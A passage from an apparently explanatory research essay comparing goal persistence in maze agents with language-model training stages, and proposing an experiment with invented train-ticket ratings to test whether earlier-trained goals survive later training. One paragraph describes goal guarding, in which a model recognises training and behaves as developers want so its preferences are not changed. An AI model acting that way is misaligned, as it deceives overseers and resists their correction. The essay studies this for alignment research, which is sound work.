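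Training a model on its own outputs does not always prevent forgetting either. *ACLArena* (2026) tested a self-distillation method, in which a model learns from supervision based on its own outputs, on agents that learn several tasks in sequence. Scores rose from 25.0 to 38.0 on a search task, but fell from 45.9 to 21.7 on a customer-service task and from 84.8 to 53.6 on following instructions.

Reinforcement learning usually preserves more of a pretrained model's earlier abilities than SFT does, but training on dissimilar tasks can still cause large losses. These studies do not test whether dispositions behave the same way. If they do, a final stage of reinforcement learning would tend to leave more of the earlier dispositions in place than SFT would, including unwanted ones.

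### How far the comparison with mazes goes

Language models resemble the maze agents in two ways. All training stages change many of the same weights, so later training can affect earlier dispositions even when its examples never mention them. Later stages also cover only a small part of what users may ask, and many policies that would do equally well on those examples would differ on other requests. Tice and colleagues' post-training largely did not cover their questions about power and deception, much as neither stage of the agents' training included mazes with two objects.

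The training stages of language models differ far more in size. Brown and Young's two stages were equally long, whereas Tice and colleagues used about 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion for SFT, a ratio of nearly 140 to 1. A language model also learns about many human goals from pretraining text before it receives any reward. This may make early dispositions harder to remove, but it also gives later training many existing behaviours to draw on.

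A developer can tell a language model what to pursue, whereas the maze agents receive only a picture. If a model chooses the cheaper of two products because the prompt asks it to save money, the choice reveals little about which goal it kept from training. Language models also train on more mixed data. A single stage may contain safety examples, mathematics and repeats of earlier material, so the first goal may never disappear as the red diamond did.

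Language models might also keep a goal through goal guarding, which Tice and colleagues discuss. In goal guarding, a model recognises that it is in training and behaves as its developers want so that training will not change its preferences. Its earlier goal could then survive even a stage that penalised every open expression of it. Nothing suggests that a maze agent with 4.8 million weights could guard its goal in this way.

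The two-object test also has no exact equivalent for language models. A model's choice can depend on the wording of a question or on which option comes first, so Tice and colleagues averaged over eight formats.

### A fair counterpart to the maze test

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) has a similar design to the maze experiment. It compares SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. SFT always comes first because it teaches the model to answer with an option number. In most comparisons, every stage before the last uses balanced data so that the model has no strong preference when the last stage begins. This isolates the effect of the last stage, but it gives the model no strong earlier preference to keep or lose.

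A closer counterpart to the maze experiments would use goals that the model could not already know. Experimenters could invent two ratings for train tickets, "velm" and "orrin", and ask a language model to choose tickets from lists without explaining the ratings. In the first stage, the tickets would show only velm, and the model would earn a reward for choosing the ticket with the most. The second stage would do the same with orrin. In the final test, the model would choose, without further learning, between a ticket with more velm and one with more orrin.

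The experimenters could vary the size of the differences and fit the probability that the model chooses the first ticket:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha\,\Delta_{\text{velm}} + \beta\,\Delta_{\text{orrin}})}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the first ticket's score minus the second's on that rating, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how much each rating affects the choice. If $\alpha$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the model would choose a ticket with five more points of velm and five fewer of orrin about 38% of the time. Tests in which the tickets differ only in velm would show whether the model can still choose by that rating.

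Other models should train on a third invented rating first and then on orrin. If velm still influences the models trained on it more than it influences these other models, the first goal has persisted. Reversing the order of velm and orrin would show whether the later goal has an advantage, and swapping the two names in half of the runs would keep a preference for one word from affecting the result. To test whether similarity between the goals matters, the experimenters could describe both ratings as measures of comfort in some runs and as unrelated qualities in others.

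Further versions could test what the language-model studies suggest. One could present tickets in tables in the first stage and in sentences in the second, then use both formats in the final test. If velm mattered much more in tables, the earlier goal would have survived mainly in its old context, as in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment. Another version could train some models with SFT and others with reinforcement learning until both groups did equally well on orrin. Comparing them would show whether less forgetting also means a stronger preference for the first goal.

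The ticket experiment could use many random seeds, because every run could start from the same pretrained model and repeat only the two short stages. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor for AI training, which made repeated runs too expensive.
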